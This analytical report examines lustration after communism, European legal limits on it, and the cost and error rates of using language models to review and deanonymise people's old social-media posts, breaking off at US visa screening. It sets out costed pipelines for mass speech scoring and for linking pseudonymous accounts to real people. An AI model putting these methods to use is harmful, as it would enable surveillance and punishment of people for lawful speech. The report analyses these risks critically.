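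The commissioner considered the files highly reliable and knew of only extremely rare cases in which the Stasi had falsely listed someone as an informer. Its officers had worked under tight control, and people who read their own files generally found them accurate. But the commissioner was also the archive's custodian, and this judgement is hard to reconcile with the Czech experience unless the Stasi kept better records than the StB or the Germans looked less hard for errors. The difference arose partly because German staff usually had reports to read, while Czech staff often had only a name in a register. At first, the German checks also commonly missed people who had been informers. "No findings" often meant that the relevant papers were still unsorted, and agencies such as the Berlin police submitted names a second time.

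From August 1998, parliament also generally barred the office from reporting anyone whose work for the Stasi had ended by 31 December 1975. The exceptions were ministers, members of parliament and some others, and cases with signs of serious crimes. The checks have continued much longer than planned. Sachsen-Anhalt's *Statistisches Material zum Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) records 172 checks in that eastern state in 2025, down from 1,240 in 2015. Of 18 checks on ministry staff, one was positive.

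### Trust and political use

Roman David tested how lustration affects trust in government with an experiment in national surveys in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland in 2007. Respondents read about an official with a compromising past, and each was randomly assigned a version of what happened next. They expressed more trust in the government if the official was dismissed or if he confessed. Exposure alone did not increase trust. Because of the random assignment, the experiment is good evidence of how people react to a proven case, but it doesn't show how they react when the file may be wrong.

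Cynthia Horne compared twelve post-communist countries over two decades and found that trust in public institutions was higher where lustration was extensive and compulsory. But whatever led some countries to lustrate thoroughly may also have raised trust.

Monika Nalepa asked why several countries waited years to begin lustration. Using game theory, surveys and interviews with politicians, she argued that opposition parties did not know how many informers the secret police had planted among their members. They held back while the files might hurt them, and parties passed lustration laws when they expected their rivals to suffer more. Poland's history fits this account. In June 1992 its interior minister sent parliament lists of politicians who appeared in secret police files, including President Lech Wałęsa, and parliament voted the government out the same night. The legal scholar Adam Czarnota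 writes that Poland adopted a lustration law only on 11 April 1997. That law required senior officials and candidates to declare whether they had collaborated, and penalised only those who lied.

### The European limits

In June 1996 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accepted lustration on certain conditions in *Measures to dismantle the heritage of former communist totalitarian systems*. The authorities had to prove guilt in each case, and the accused had to have a right of defence, the presumption of innocence and a right of appeal to a court. The Assembly referred to guidelines by its rapporteur, the Romanian politician Adrian Severin, in *Report on measures to dismantle the heritage of former communist totalitarian systems* (1996). He proposed that no ban should last longer than five years, that lustration should preferably end by 1999, and that nothing a person did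 before the age of 18 should count. He also proposed disregarding everything before 1980, reasoning that someone who had violated no human rights for ten years was unlikely to do so in future.

Unlike these texts, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind governments. The Court has never drawn up a closed list of requirements, according to the Open Dialogue Foundation's *Council of Europe standards on lustration*, so the limits have to be pieced together from its cases. In *Matyjek v. Poland* (2007), a member of parliament accused of lying in his declaration could read the secret evidence only in the Polish court's registry and could not take his notes away. The European Court found his trial unfair. In *Ādamsons v. Latvia* (2008), Latvia had barred a former interior minister from standing for parliament because he had once served in Soviet border troops, which were formally part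 of the KGB. The European Court found this category too broad and held that, so many years later, the state needed to show something about him personally. *Polyakh and Others v. Ukraine* (2019) concerned a 2014 law that removed civil servants for ten years, in some cases merely for having held their posts for a year under President Viktor Yanukovych. The European Court again found a violation, because nobody had examined what these people had done.

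Most of these limits could apply to the review of posts with little change. Officials can show people the posts held against them, with the surrounding discussion, more easily than they can open a secret file. They can ignore what people wrote as minors and consider how they have behaved since, as German labour judges did. Appeals are harder to carry over because people must first know about the decision. Under lustration they received a certificate, but a rejected job applicant may hear nothing.

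An end date is the limit on lustration least likely to carry over to reviews of old speech, because a speech archive grows every day and there will never be a time when everyone in it has retired. Governments kept postponing the end of lustration even though its archives closed in 1989. The Czech law was due to expire in 1996, but parliament extended it and in 2000 removed the time limit, both times over the veto of President Václav Havel, a former dissident. The Czech Constitutional Court upheld the change in *Pl. ÚS 9/01* (2001), partly because the country still lacked the civil service law that its constitution required. Parliament has since passed one, and the amended lustration act refers to it, but lustration continues.

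Severin's guidelines would rule out most review of old posts. They bar lustration for "personal opinions or beliefs", and for belonging to an organisation that was legal at the time unless the person was senior in one that seriously violated human rights. They also limit lustration to positions with power over security, justice or government policy. The nurse in section 1 would be protected on both counts, since her comments were opinions and her job gives her no such power.

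## How does an automated review of a speech archive work, and what does it cost?

An automated review of old speech follows much the same steps as a search of the Stasi files, except that software does the searching and nearly all of the reading. The reviewer obtains the posts, links accounts to people, scores every post against a written rule, combines each person's scores into one result, and ranks the people by that result. A language model then drafts a report on those near the top, and an official decides what to do about them.

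### Obtaining the posts

The cheapest way to obtain someone's posts is to ask for their account names. A hospital or consulate can put the question on its application form, and can then reject applicants for leaving out an account as well as for what they posted. The answers also show who owns each account, which is otherwise the expensive part of the job.

Without a form, a reviewer can get posts from the platforms. Many let outside programs fetch public posts, usually up to a limit or for a fee, and a reviewer who ignores a platform's terms can copy the pages one at a time. A government may be able to order a company to hand over the posts together with the email address and phone number behind each account. Private employers can't do that, but they can buy personal records from data brokers, companies that gather them from many sources.

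A review can also use old copies of an archive. For one experiment, Lermen and colleagues used bulk copies of Reddit's public comments that anyone can download. Such copies matter especially for old speech, because deleting a comment today does not remove it from a copy made last year.

### Scoring each post

Reviewers could search posts by keyword long before language models existed. To apply the rule from section 1 against hiring anyone who has "undermined the alliance", a clerk might search for the ally's name and words such as "withdraw" and "warmonger". The search would return every post containing any of these terms, including posts defending the alliance. It would miss the nurse if she had written only "their war, our ambulances".

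With a language model, the reviewer writes down what counts as undermining the alliance, perhaps with a few examples, and the model returns a score for each post and, on request, a reason. Given the article she was commenting on, a model can catch the remark about ambulances. It can also apply a rule written in English to posts in Turkish or Tagalog, whereas a keyword search needs a new list for every language and someone who knows the slang. Older classifiers could learn to recognise indirect remarks, but only after people had labelled many examples by hand, and each new rule required a new set of labelled examples. A reviewer using a language model can change the rule by editing a sentence and then review the archive again.

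Social scientists already classify text this way. They write a codebook, a set of definitions for labeling texts, and have a model apply it. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) notes that researchers have used models to classify millions of social media posts, and cites studies in which models matched or beat human coders on common tasks of this kind. A ministry's rule also serves as a codebook, but its labels have consequences for the people who wrote the posts.

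### From scores to a report

Each post has its own score, so the reviewer has to combine the scores into a result for each person. If the reviewer uses each person's highest score, one sharp remark from 2016 is enough to put a nurse near the top of the list, whereas averaging would hide that remark among years of posts about recipes and night shifts. Counting the posts above a threshold avoids both extremes, but it moves people who post a lot up the list, partly because each extra post is another chance of a mistaken flag.

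The next step is to rank the cases, because officials can review only so many. The simplest method sorts people by score. Another shows a model two cases at a time, has it choose the stronger one, and ranks the cases by the results. Lermen and colleagues used this second method to sort their guesses about which accounts belonged to the same person, with 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons each. It improved the results considerably in one experiment, but in another it did worse than sorting by the confidence score that a stronger model had given each guess.

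For people near the top, a model can write a summary with quotations, dates and links. A busy official might read only the summary without opening the links, and the model's output would then in effect determine the decision.

### What reading costs

The basic cost of reading an archive is the number of people × posts per person × tokens per post × price per token. Suppose a government reviews 1.5 million people who have each written 2,000 posts of 50 tokens.

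$$1{,}500{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 50 = 150 \text{ billion tokens}$$

OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its GPT-6 models. At that price, feeding the model an archive of 150 billion tokens from 1.5 million people would cost 15,000 dollars, or one cent per person. Google Cloud estimates that a token is roughly four characters, so the archive would take up about 600 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

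But 15,000 dollars only pays for feeding in the posts. The model also needs the rule, and it has to answer. If $N$ is the number of posts, $t$ the tokens in a post, $s$ the tokens in the instructions, $g$ the number of posts in each request, and $a$ the tokens in the answer for each post, then the cost is

$$C = N\left[\left(t + \frac{s}{g}\right)p_{\text{in}} + a\,p_{\text{out}}\right]$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of input and output. GPT-6 Luna's output costs 50 cents per million tokens, five times as much as its input. Assume instructions of 500 tokens, which is about a page, and a bare score of 10 tokens per post. If the reviewer sends the 3 billion posts one at a time, the instructions go out 3 billion times and make up most of the bill, which rises to 180,000 dollars. If each request contains 25 posts, the bill falls to 36,000 dollars.

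Real projects can achieve that 80 percent saving. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* compared group sizes from 1 to 1,000 texts across eight models and 960,000 classifications. Grouping 25 texts and asking four questions in the same request saved over 80 percent, yet researchers nearly always send one text and one question at a time. Asking several questions at once may be more useful to a government than grouping texts. Once it is paying to have the posts read, it can add a question about a different kind of disloyalty for little more than the cost of another 10 tokens of output per post, which is 15,000 dollars in this example.

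OpenAI also charges half price for jobs that can wait, as a review of ten-year-old posts nearly always can. This would cut the cost from 36,000 dollars to 18,000.

Actual bills have been higher than these figures. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of what people write on social media about harms from AI, processed 10.68 million items with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for 3,514.92 dollars, or about 33 cents per 1,000. At that rate, 3 billion posts would cost nearly a million dollars. The study's bill was higher because each item took about 700 tokens of input, many times the length of a typical post, and about 180 tokens of output, which could include a certainty score and a written justification. Output accounted for two thirds of the total. A government might well pay for justifications, at least for the posts that score high, because officials would want them when challenged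 about a flag.

The choice of model makes an even larger difference. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested 19 language models on the same 7,977 texts, and the cost of labeling ranged from 4 cents to 7.90 dollars per 1,000 texts. At the highest rate, labeling the 3 billion posts would cost almost 24 million dollars. The paper also tested a compromise, in which a cheap model labels everything and a stronger model handles only the texts the first labeled with low confidence. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the stronger model, the combination came within half a percentage point of Gemini's own accuracy on the typical task, at 56 percent of the cost of using Gemini alone.

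A reviewer can also filter before any language model reads a post. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) looked for posts on the social network Bluesky to which an existing fact-checking note might apply. A filter on length and word statistics, which cost nothing in model fees, removed nearly half of every million posts. The system then computed an embedding for each of the rest. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that software can quickly find texts on similar subjects. Embeddings for 520,000 posts cost 2.41 dollars and left about 10,700 posts, roughly 1 percent, for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, to judge. That last step cost 149 of the total 151 dollars. (At the list price in OpenAI's *Pricing*, the embedding bill implies about 36 tokens per post, so 50 is a reasonable assumption for short posts, though forum comments often run longer.)

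The Bluesky system judged each post that passed its filter against three notes. A review with a single rule would need only one judgement per post, so it would cost about 52 dollars per million posts, or 156,000 dollars for the archive. That is more than it would cost to have GPT-6 Luna read everything, but it pays for a stronger judge. However, a filter keeps only posts that look relevant, so it might drop "their war, our ambulances".

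Human readers would take far longer. At five seconds a post, reading 3 billion posts would take about 4.2 million hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 2,300 people. Five seconds is probably too little. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers earned 9 pounds an hour to label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech, and their pay covered nearly 19 seconds of work per comment. Including the platform's fee, each comment cost 8.3 cents to label, compared with about a tenth of a cent with GPT-5.2.

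| Method for 3 billion posts by 1.5 million people | Total, in dollars | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, posts only | 15,000 | 1 cent |
| GPT-6 Luna with instructions and scores, one post per request | 180,000 | 12 cents |
| The same, 25 posts per request | 36,000 | 2.4 cents |
| The same, 25 posts per request, at half price for jobs that can wait | 18,000 | 1.2 cents |
| Filter first, then GPT-5.6 Sol on about 1 percent of posts | 156,000 | 10 cents |
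| At the rate paid in *Move Fast and Mend Things* | 987,000 | 66 cents |
| Crowd workers at the rate in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | 250 million | 166 dollars |

These figures scale with the assumptions, so reviewing people who have written 200 posts each instead of 2,000 would cost a tenth as much. They exclude the cost of the staff who run the system and of the posts themselves. The posts could be free for a government that can order a platform to cooperate, but very expensive for a private buyer.

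Writing the reports adds little to the cost. Suppose 1 percent of the 1.5 million people, or 15,000, rank high enough to need one. If GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive general model on the same list, reread everything they ever posted and wrote 1,000 tokens about each person, it would cost 1.05 dollars per person, or about 16,000 dollars altogether. An official who spent ten minutes on each report would need 2,500 hours, a little over one person's working year.

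### Linking accounts to people

Many people post under their own names or list their accounts on a public profile, and linking those accounts costs almost nothing. Pseudonymous accounts are harder to link. Lermen and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of how well language models can do this, using two approaches.

One was an agent, a model that can search the web and decide what to look up next. This system, described in section 1, correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users at 90 percent precision. Each profile cost between 1 and 4 dollars. The agent did less well on Reddit, where it correctly named 13 of 25 academics, with 5 wrong answers, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with 1 wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the career posts were too generic to point to one person.

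The other approach was a four-stage pipeline, designed to let the researchers see what each stage contributed and set the precision they wanted. In the extract stage, a model condenses a user's posts into a profile of lasting facts, such as occupation, city and hobbies. In the search stage, embeddings are used to find the most similar profiles in a large pool. In the reason stage, a stronger model compares the shortlisted profiles in detail and chooses one or none. In the calibrate stage, the system estimates how likely each match is to be right and discards those below a threshold.

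The main test began with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users, after the researchers had stripped names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts. A hospital that wants to know what an applicant has written under a pseudonym would also start with a name and a career history. At 99 percent precision, the full pipeline found 45.1 percent of the accounts, embedding search alone found 4.4 percent, and an older method found 0.1 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from the reason stage. The older method adapts a technique that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2008, when they matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It needs the facts about each person in a fixed table instead of ordinary prose.

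The share of accounts the pipeline found fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. At 90 percent precision, it found 68 percent of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. The researchers projected that it would find about 45 percent among a million.

Another experiment, closer to the problem of old speech, simulated connecting an account that somebody abandoned years ago with the one they use now. The researchers took Reddit users with at least three years of activity and split each one's comments by date into an earlier and a later half, leaving out a year in between so that the two halves did not discuss the same news. The pipeline then tried to match 5,000 earlier halves to the right later ones among 10,000 candidates. It found about a third of them at 99 percent precision, while a version of the older method, which compared the forums that people posted in,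 found almost none.

Both halves came from the same account, though, and someone who deliberately keeps two accounts separate probably writes less similarly in them. Each half also had to contain at least 100 comments, so the nurse with her forty comments would not have qualified. A separate test matched users across Reddit's film forums using only their opinions about films, and how much they had written made a large difference. At 90 percent precision, the pipeline found 3 percent of the users who had discussed one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had discussed ten or more.

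Recall is likely to be lower in real use, because the Hacker News profiles were easier to identify than most (section 1). Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to stay closer to the test result, since a well-calibrated system can decline to answer when a profile contains little identifying information.

The base-rate problem from section 1 also applies here, because many of the people a government searches for will have no pseudonymous account. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, a simpler version of the pipeline would still find about 9 percent of the existing accounts at 90 percent precision. When true matches are rare, a careful reviewer can therefore preserve precision by accepting lower recall.

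Newer tests suggest that the models have improved since, or at least that the result does not depend on one team's system. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, removed the names, and had agents with web search try to identify each person. The five best configurations identified 47 to 48 percent. Two of them used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Among the answers that the models marked as high-confidence, six configurations were right 89 to 97 percent of the time. The people in this test had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to their web pages, so they too were easier to find than most.

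Language models can now identify some accounts without any searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single recent Reddit comment and asked for the username, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right user for 31 percent of the comments, and for 69 percent of those by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was right for 17 percent. The models seem to recognise people whose writing was in their training data. Fable 5.2 was almost never right about users it had rated as completely unfamiliar. On all the public texts in the study, including stories and scientific papers, it was right 87 percent of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25 percent. A username doesn't reveal a legal name, but it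 leads to everything else the account has published. Deleting old posts doesn't prevent this kind of identification, because existing models have already learned from them.

At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, linking accounts to people costs far more than reading. If all 1.5 million people in the example had pseudonymous accounts and the agent searched for each of them, linking would cost between 1.5 and 6 million dollars, or roughly 40 to 170 times the 36,000 dollars for reading. Lermen and colleagues expect the cost to keep falling, but prices for small models have moved in both directions. GPT-6 Luna's input costs half as much as its predecessor's did, while Google's Flash-Lite models have gone from 10 cents per million tokens to 30 over three versions. Wen and Li allowed each agent up to ten web searches per person, and OpenAI charges 10 dollars per 1,000 searches. At that rate,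 ten searches for each of 1.5 million people would cost 150,000 dollars even if the model were free.

A reviewer can avoid most of the cost of linking accounts to people by reading the posts first and linking only the flagged accounts. A prosecutor looking for offenders on a platform doesn't need to know who all 1.5 million account holders are. If the model flags 1 percent of the accounts, the agent has to search for only 15,000 people, at a cost of 15,000 to 60,000 dollars. This doesn't work for a hospital or a consulate, because it starts with a list of names and doesn't know which accounts to read. Asking for account names on an application form would save such a reviewer more money than any likely fall in the price of tokens.

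## How often does automated review misjudge people?

Researchers measure a model's mistakes by comparing its labels with human readers' labels for the same posts. The tests closest to a review of old speech come from social scientists who use models to sort posts by political stance or detect hate speech. Most of these tests use smaller or older models than GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models may well do better.

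Oded (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, sorted Reddit comments about the war in Gaza into pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian and undefined. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave most of 1,057 comments the same label as a human annotator. Oded then trained a much cheaper program on the model's labels and used it to label 2.7 million comments, although it matched the annotator less well than GPT-4o mini did.

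Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, tested open-weight models on 803 German posts from Facebook and Telegram. An annotator trained in antisemitism research labelled all the posts, and a second annotator without that training labelled about half. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) classified tweets by their stance on Russia and Europe. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) used phi-4, a small Microsoft model, to classify the stance of news about the war in Ukraine.

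| Study | Model against human labels | Two people against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Oded | 87% agreement | only one annotator |
| Wiedemann and Wehrend, best model | 88% agreement | 86% agreement |
| *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* | 81% precision and recall | 85% agreement |
| *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* | 70–73% agreement | 86% agreement |

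People who had studied the instructions still disagreed about roughly one text in seven. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), seven models classified Reddit comments about misinformation, and at least six of them agreed on only a quarter of the comments, so a person's result could depend on which model the ministry bought. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 judged political stance more consistently than human raters did, but consistent judgments can still be wrong.

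An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model tends to flag harmless texts or miss harmful ones. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave models about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, and asked which to flag. The texts tested general safety, not politics. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, flagged 85 percent of the harmless texts, while the similarly small OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 percent of them but missed more than half of the harmful ones. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini flagged 5.7 percent of the harmless texts and missed 25 percent of the harmful ones, and the newer gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7 percent and missed 19 percent.

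### Typical mistakes

Suppose a reviewer is applying the rule from section 1 against people who have "undermined the alliance". A supporter of the alliance once wrote, "Sure, let's abandon our friends, what could possibly go wrong?" A model that takes this literally will flag a loyal citizen. Irony is especially hard in languages with little training data. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) puts the score of models such as GPT-4 for implicit hatred in Bangla at around 0.70, and lower when posts use sarcasm or emoji. (The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.)

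Another applicant wrote, "My uncle calls our allies murderers, and I've stopped inviting him to dinner." The post contains the offending word, but the writer objects to its use. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent Chinese models on a standard set of short English sentences. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of at least 95 percent. But one, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, misjudged 27 of the 173 sentences that quoted hatred to challenge it, even though its explanations show that it had identified the quotations. Better models seem to make this mistake less often. Wiedemann and Wehrend found that older models wrongly flagged fewer critical or neutral reports when they were also given the author's name, but that the newest models did almost as well without it.

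Groups often adopt insults aimed at them. Veterans of the alliance's wars might call each other "warmonger" with affection, and a model could read a birthday greeting between two of them as an attack on the army. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how models judged 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had also judged each post. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, agreed poorly with these judges, with Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is agreement at the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on a word reclaimed within Black communities. Earlier classifiers had also tended to treat African American dialect as a sign of toxicity.

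Rewriting the rule may not help. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models adopted the new wording in their explanations, but some made better decisions and others made worse ones. Wang and Song found that two of their models missed hateful sentences about women more often than identical sentences about other groups, by 8 and 4 percentage points. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic narrowed the gap only slightly. The definition did not mention immigrants, and one model then missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before. A ministry that edits its rule could therefore unintentionally change how the review treats other groups.

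As Section 4 noted, a model can apply an English rule to posts in Turkish or Tagalog, but it may apply the rule less well. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) found that several open models struggled with Tagalog and Tamil, though they did well in Vietnamese and Indonesian. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites a substantial drop in Turkish, and *Explain the Flag* (2026) found lower precision in Greek than in English or French. An immigration office would also see many posts that mix languages. Someone might write "Leave the alliance" in English and continue in Tagalog, "is what my foolish cousin keeps shouting", and a model that misread the Tagalog could attribute the cousin's view to the writer. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), most safety tests contain no mixed-language text, so nobody knows how often models misjudge it.

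The mistake most specific to old speech comes from words whose meaning has since changed. Suppose that in 2016 churchgoers greeted each other online with "Peace first!", and that in 2022 a banned party adopted the phrase as its slogan. A model that learned mostly from recent text may take the greeting for support of the party. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive. The researchers worked around this while building a dictionary of such words by showing the model only the definitions, but a reviewer of whole posts can't hide the words. The opposite mistake also happens. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts dated 2017 to 2022 and found that most were worse at recognising hateful posts when the posts were more recent. The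 researchers suspect that the models relied on older meanings, such as reading "gammon" as ham rather than as a political insult. Giving the model each post's date might reduce both mistakes, but neither study tested that.

### When few people meet the criterion

This example assumes that 1 percent of the 1.5 million people from section 4, or 15,000, meet the criterion, and that the program catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would produce 13,500 correct flags and 74,250 wrong ones, so about 15 percent of its flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others, it would produce 14,850 wrong flags, and about 48 percent of its flags would be correct, still slightly less than half.

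The 5 percent is close to the best result in Hu's test, but that test included texts chosen to mislead models. Ordinary posts are easier, as the German study illustrates. Wiedemann and Wehrend's figures imply that gpt-oss 120b, the model they chose for their full analysis, wrongly flagged about 17 percent of the harmless posts in the test set. They had deliberately filled much of that set with likely cases of antisemitism. When the same model labelled all 58,411 Facebook posts they had collected, it flagged fewer than 2 percent, counting both correct and wrong flags.

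A ministry would also struggle to find out whom its program had missed. *Beyond the pale* (2026) describes a search for extremist documents in a large collection of AI training text. The researchers gave up on estimating how many they had missed, because such documents were probably too rare to turn up in a random sample of the rejected ones. In the example of 1.5 million people, the program misses 1,500 who meet the criterion, among about 1.4 million it does not flag. An official who carefully reviewed a random 1,000 of the unflagged people would expect to find about one who meets the criterion.

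### Long archives

The 5 percent was a rate per person, but studies usually measure errors per post, so the length of someone's archive matters. If $f$ is the chance of a false flag on one post, $n$ is the number of posts and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If each post has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, someone with 2,000 posts has an 86 percent chance of at least one false flag. The nurse, with forty comments, would have a 4 percent chance.

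| Posts written | 0.01% false flags per post | 0.1% per post | 1% per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |

If each person has written 2,000 posts and one flagged post is enough to flag the person, the program can wrongly flag only about one post in 39,000 to keep the error rate at 5 percent of people. Hu's test contained about 700 harmless texts, too few to distinguish such a program from one that wrongly flags ten times as many posts.

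Errors cluster by person, because people repeat themselves. Someone who is ironic in one post will be ironic in many, and a model that misreads one of them will probably misread others. As an extreme case, suppose the model wrongly flags 1 percent of the posts by one person in ten, because it misunderstands how they write, and never errs on anyone else. The average error rate is still 0.1 percent per post. But only about 10 percent of people with 2,000 posts would have a false flag, compared with 86 percent if every post had the same independent chance of error, and each of them would have about twenty.

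How well it works to require several flags before taking action depends on whether errors are independent. If they are, requiring five flags reduces the share of innocent people affected from 86 percent to about 5 percent. If errors are instead concentrated on people whom the model consistently misreads, the requirement protects almost nobody, because those people have far more than five flags each. An official who sees twenty flagged posts by one person will also find the case convincing, although all twenty may come from one misunderstanding. Real errors presumably lie between these two cases, so requiring several flags helps, but less than the calculation for independent errors suggests.

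Using a second model as a check has a similar weakness, because it can make the same mistakes as the first. All four of Wang and Song's models misjudged the same 26 sentences, when independent errors would have produced about three such cases. In 24 of the 26, the models used a broader definition of hate speech than the test did, counting insults like "You are human garbage" when the test counted only attacks on protected groups.

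### Human review of flags

The usual remedy is to have an official check every flag. At ten minutes per person, as in section 4, checking the 87,750 people flagged in the main example would take 14,625 hours, or about eight people's work for a year, which a government could easily afford. If the officials approved all the correct flags and rejected 80 percent of the wrong ones, the final list would still contain 14,850 innocent people, along with the 13,500 who were correctly flagged. If they rejected only 20 percent of the wrong flags, 59,400 innocent people would remain.

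How many of the machine's judgments human reviewers reject depends on how far they defer to it, a tendency called automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

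Effort also affects how many errors reviewers catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures. People with a favourable view of AI also caught fewer errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Reviewers of speech would probably find it even easier to go along with the machine, because a careful person can find the right figure in a report, while whether a post undermines the alliance is debatable.

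Official software can also make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The UK Home Office has used a program called IPIC to recommend the next step in immigration cases. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that staff consider each recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Even if both accounts are accurate, an official with a backlog would save time by accepting recommendations.

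But people do not always defer to the AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when specialists did tasks similar to their usual work, and stronger among paid online participants with no stake in the task. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), people labelled posts before seeing the AI's suggestions. They then changed only about 16 percent of their labels, leaving more than half of the final labels different from the AI's.

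An official could likewise read the posts before seeing the flag. But if officials receive only flagged people's files, they will know the program's verdict anyway, so the ministry would have to mix in files of unflagged people. Sending officials only the cases where the model reports low confidence doesn't solve the problem either, because models often report high confidence when they are wrong. MiniMax M3.1 Flash reported at least 90 percent confidence in 84 percent of its errors on Wang and Song's test.

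### Criteria without a right answer

The calculations above ignore the problem from section 1 that two officials may disagree about whether a remark breaks a rule. Suppose the rule is against "anti-American" posts, and the two officials disagree about a post that reads "We should stop paying for Washington's wars." A better model can predict one official's judgment more accurately, but it can't show which official is right.

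In the German study, agreement between annotators depended heavily on the wording of the criterion. Wiedemann and Wehrend divided antisemitism into 26 categories and had two annotators apply them. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.92 for comparisons of Israel with Nazi Germany, 0.30 for portraying Jews or Israelis as liars, and 0.23 for blaming Israel alone for the conflict. Some of these categories had few examples, so the exact values are unreliable, but the annotators agreed most when they could look for a particular comparison and least when they had to judge what a writer was implying. Scholars also dispute the definition of antisemitism used for the categories, partly because critics say its examples blur the line between hostility to Jews and criticism of Israeli policy.

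A criterion can also go out of date. One of the 26 categories covers accusations that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza. Wiedemann and Wehrend note that more and more observers consider the accusation justified, but argue that it probably was not yet justified in the months they studied, which ended in January 2024. A reviewer would therefore have to decide whether to judge a post by what people knew when its author wrote it or by what they know now.

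Wrong flags waste investigators' time, so a government trying to find particular opponents has good reason to reduce them, but one that wants to spread fear may not mind them. Hans Josef Horchem, the Hamburg intelligence chief in section 2, thought the signal to sympathisers mattered more than a complete list, and wrong flags can strengthen that signal. If the program punished only real breaches, people could safely criticise the government up to the line, but if it sometimes punishes harmless jokes, the cautious choice is to avoid the subject or post less about anything.

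This has a limit, because threats work only if obedience brings some safety. If innocent people were flagged as often as critics, nobody would gain by keeping quiet. In the main example, the program flags 90 percent of those who meet the criterion and 5 percent of the rest, so people are still safer keeping quiet, even though most of those flagged are innocent. Wrong flags also hurt the government. A hospital that rejects good nurses is left short of nurses, and rejected applicants may protest or sue, as they did in West Germany.

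## Which governments punish old posts now, and how much of the work is automated?

Since 2020, authorities in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Hong Kong have punished people for things they had published earlier, sometimes years earlier or before the relevant rule existed. Where the details are public, people did most of the searching and reading, often starting from a tip or a list. The fullest evidence comes from the United States, where officials had to testify in 2025 about how they had chosen their targets.

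### Visa checks in the United States

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14161, which requires the government to ensure that foreigners it admits do not "bear hostile attitudes" toward the country's citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles.

On 28 February Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent more than 200 diplomatic posts a cable headed "Catch and Revoke". The cable told consular officers to use law enforcement systems to keep watching visa holders, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it, according to *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), a federal judge's decision on the arrests described below. A second cable, in March, required officers to screen the social media of visa applicants and visa holders.

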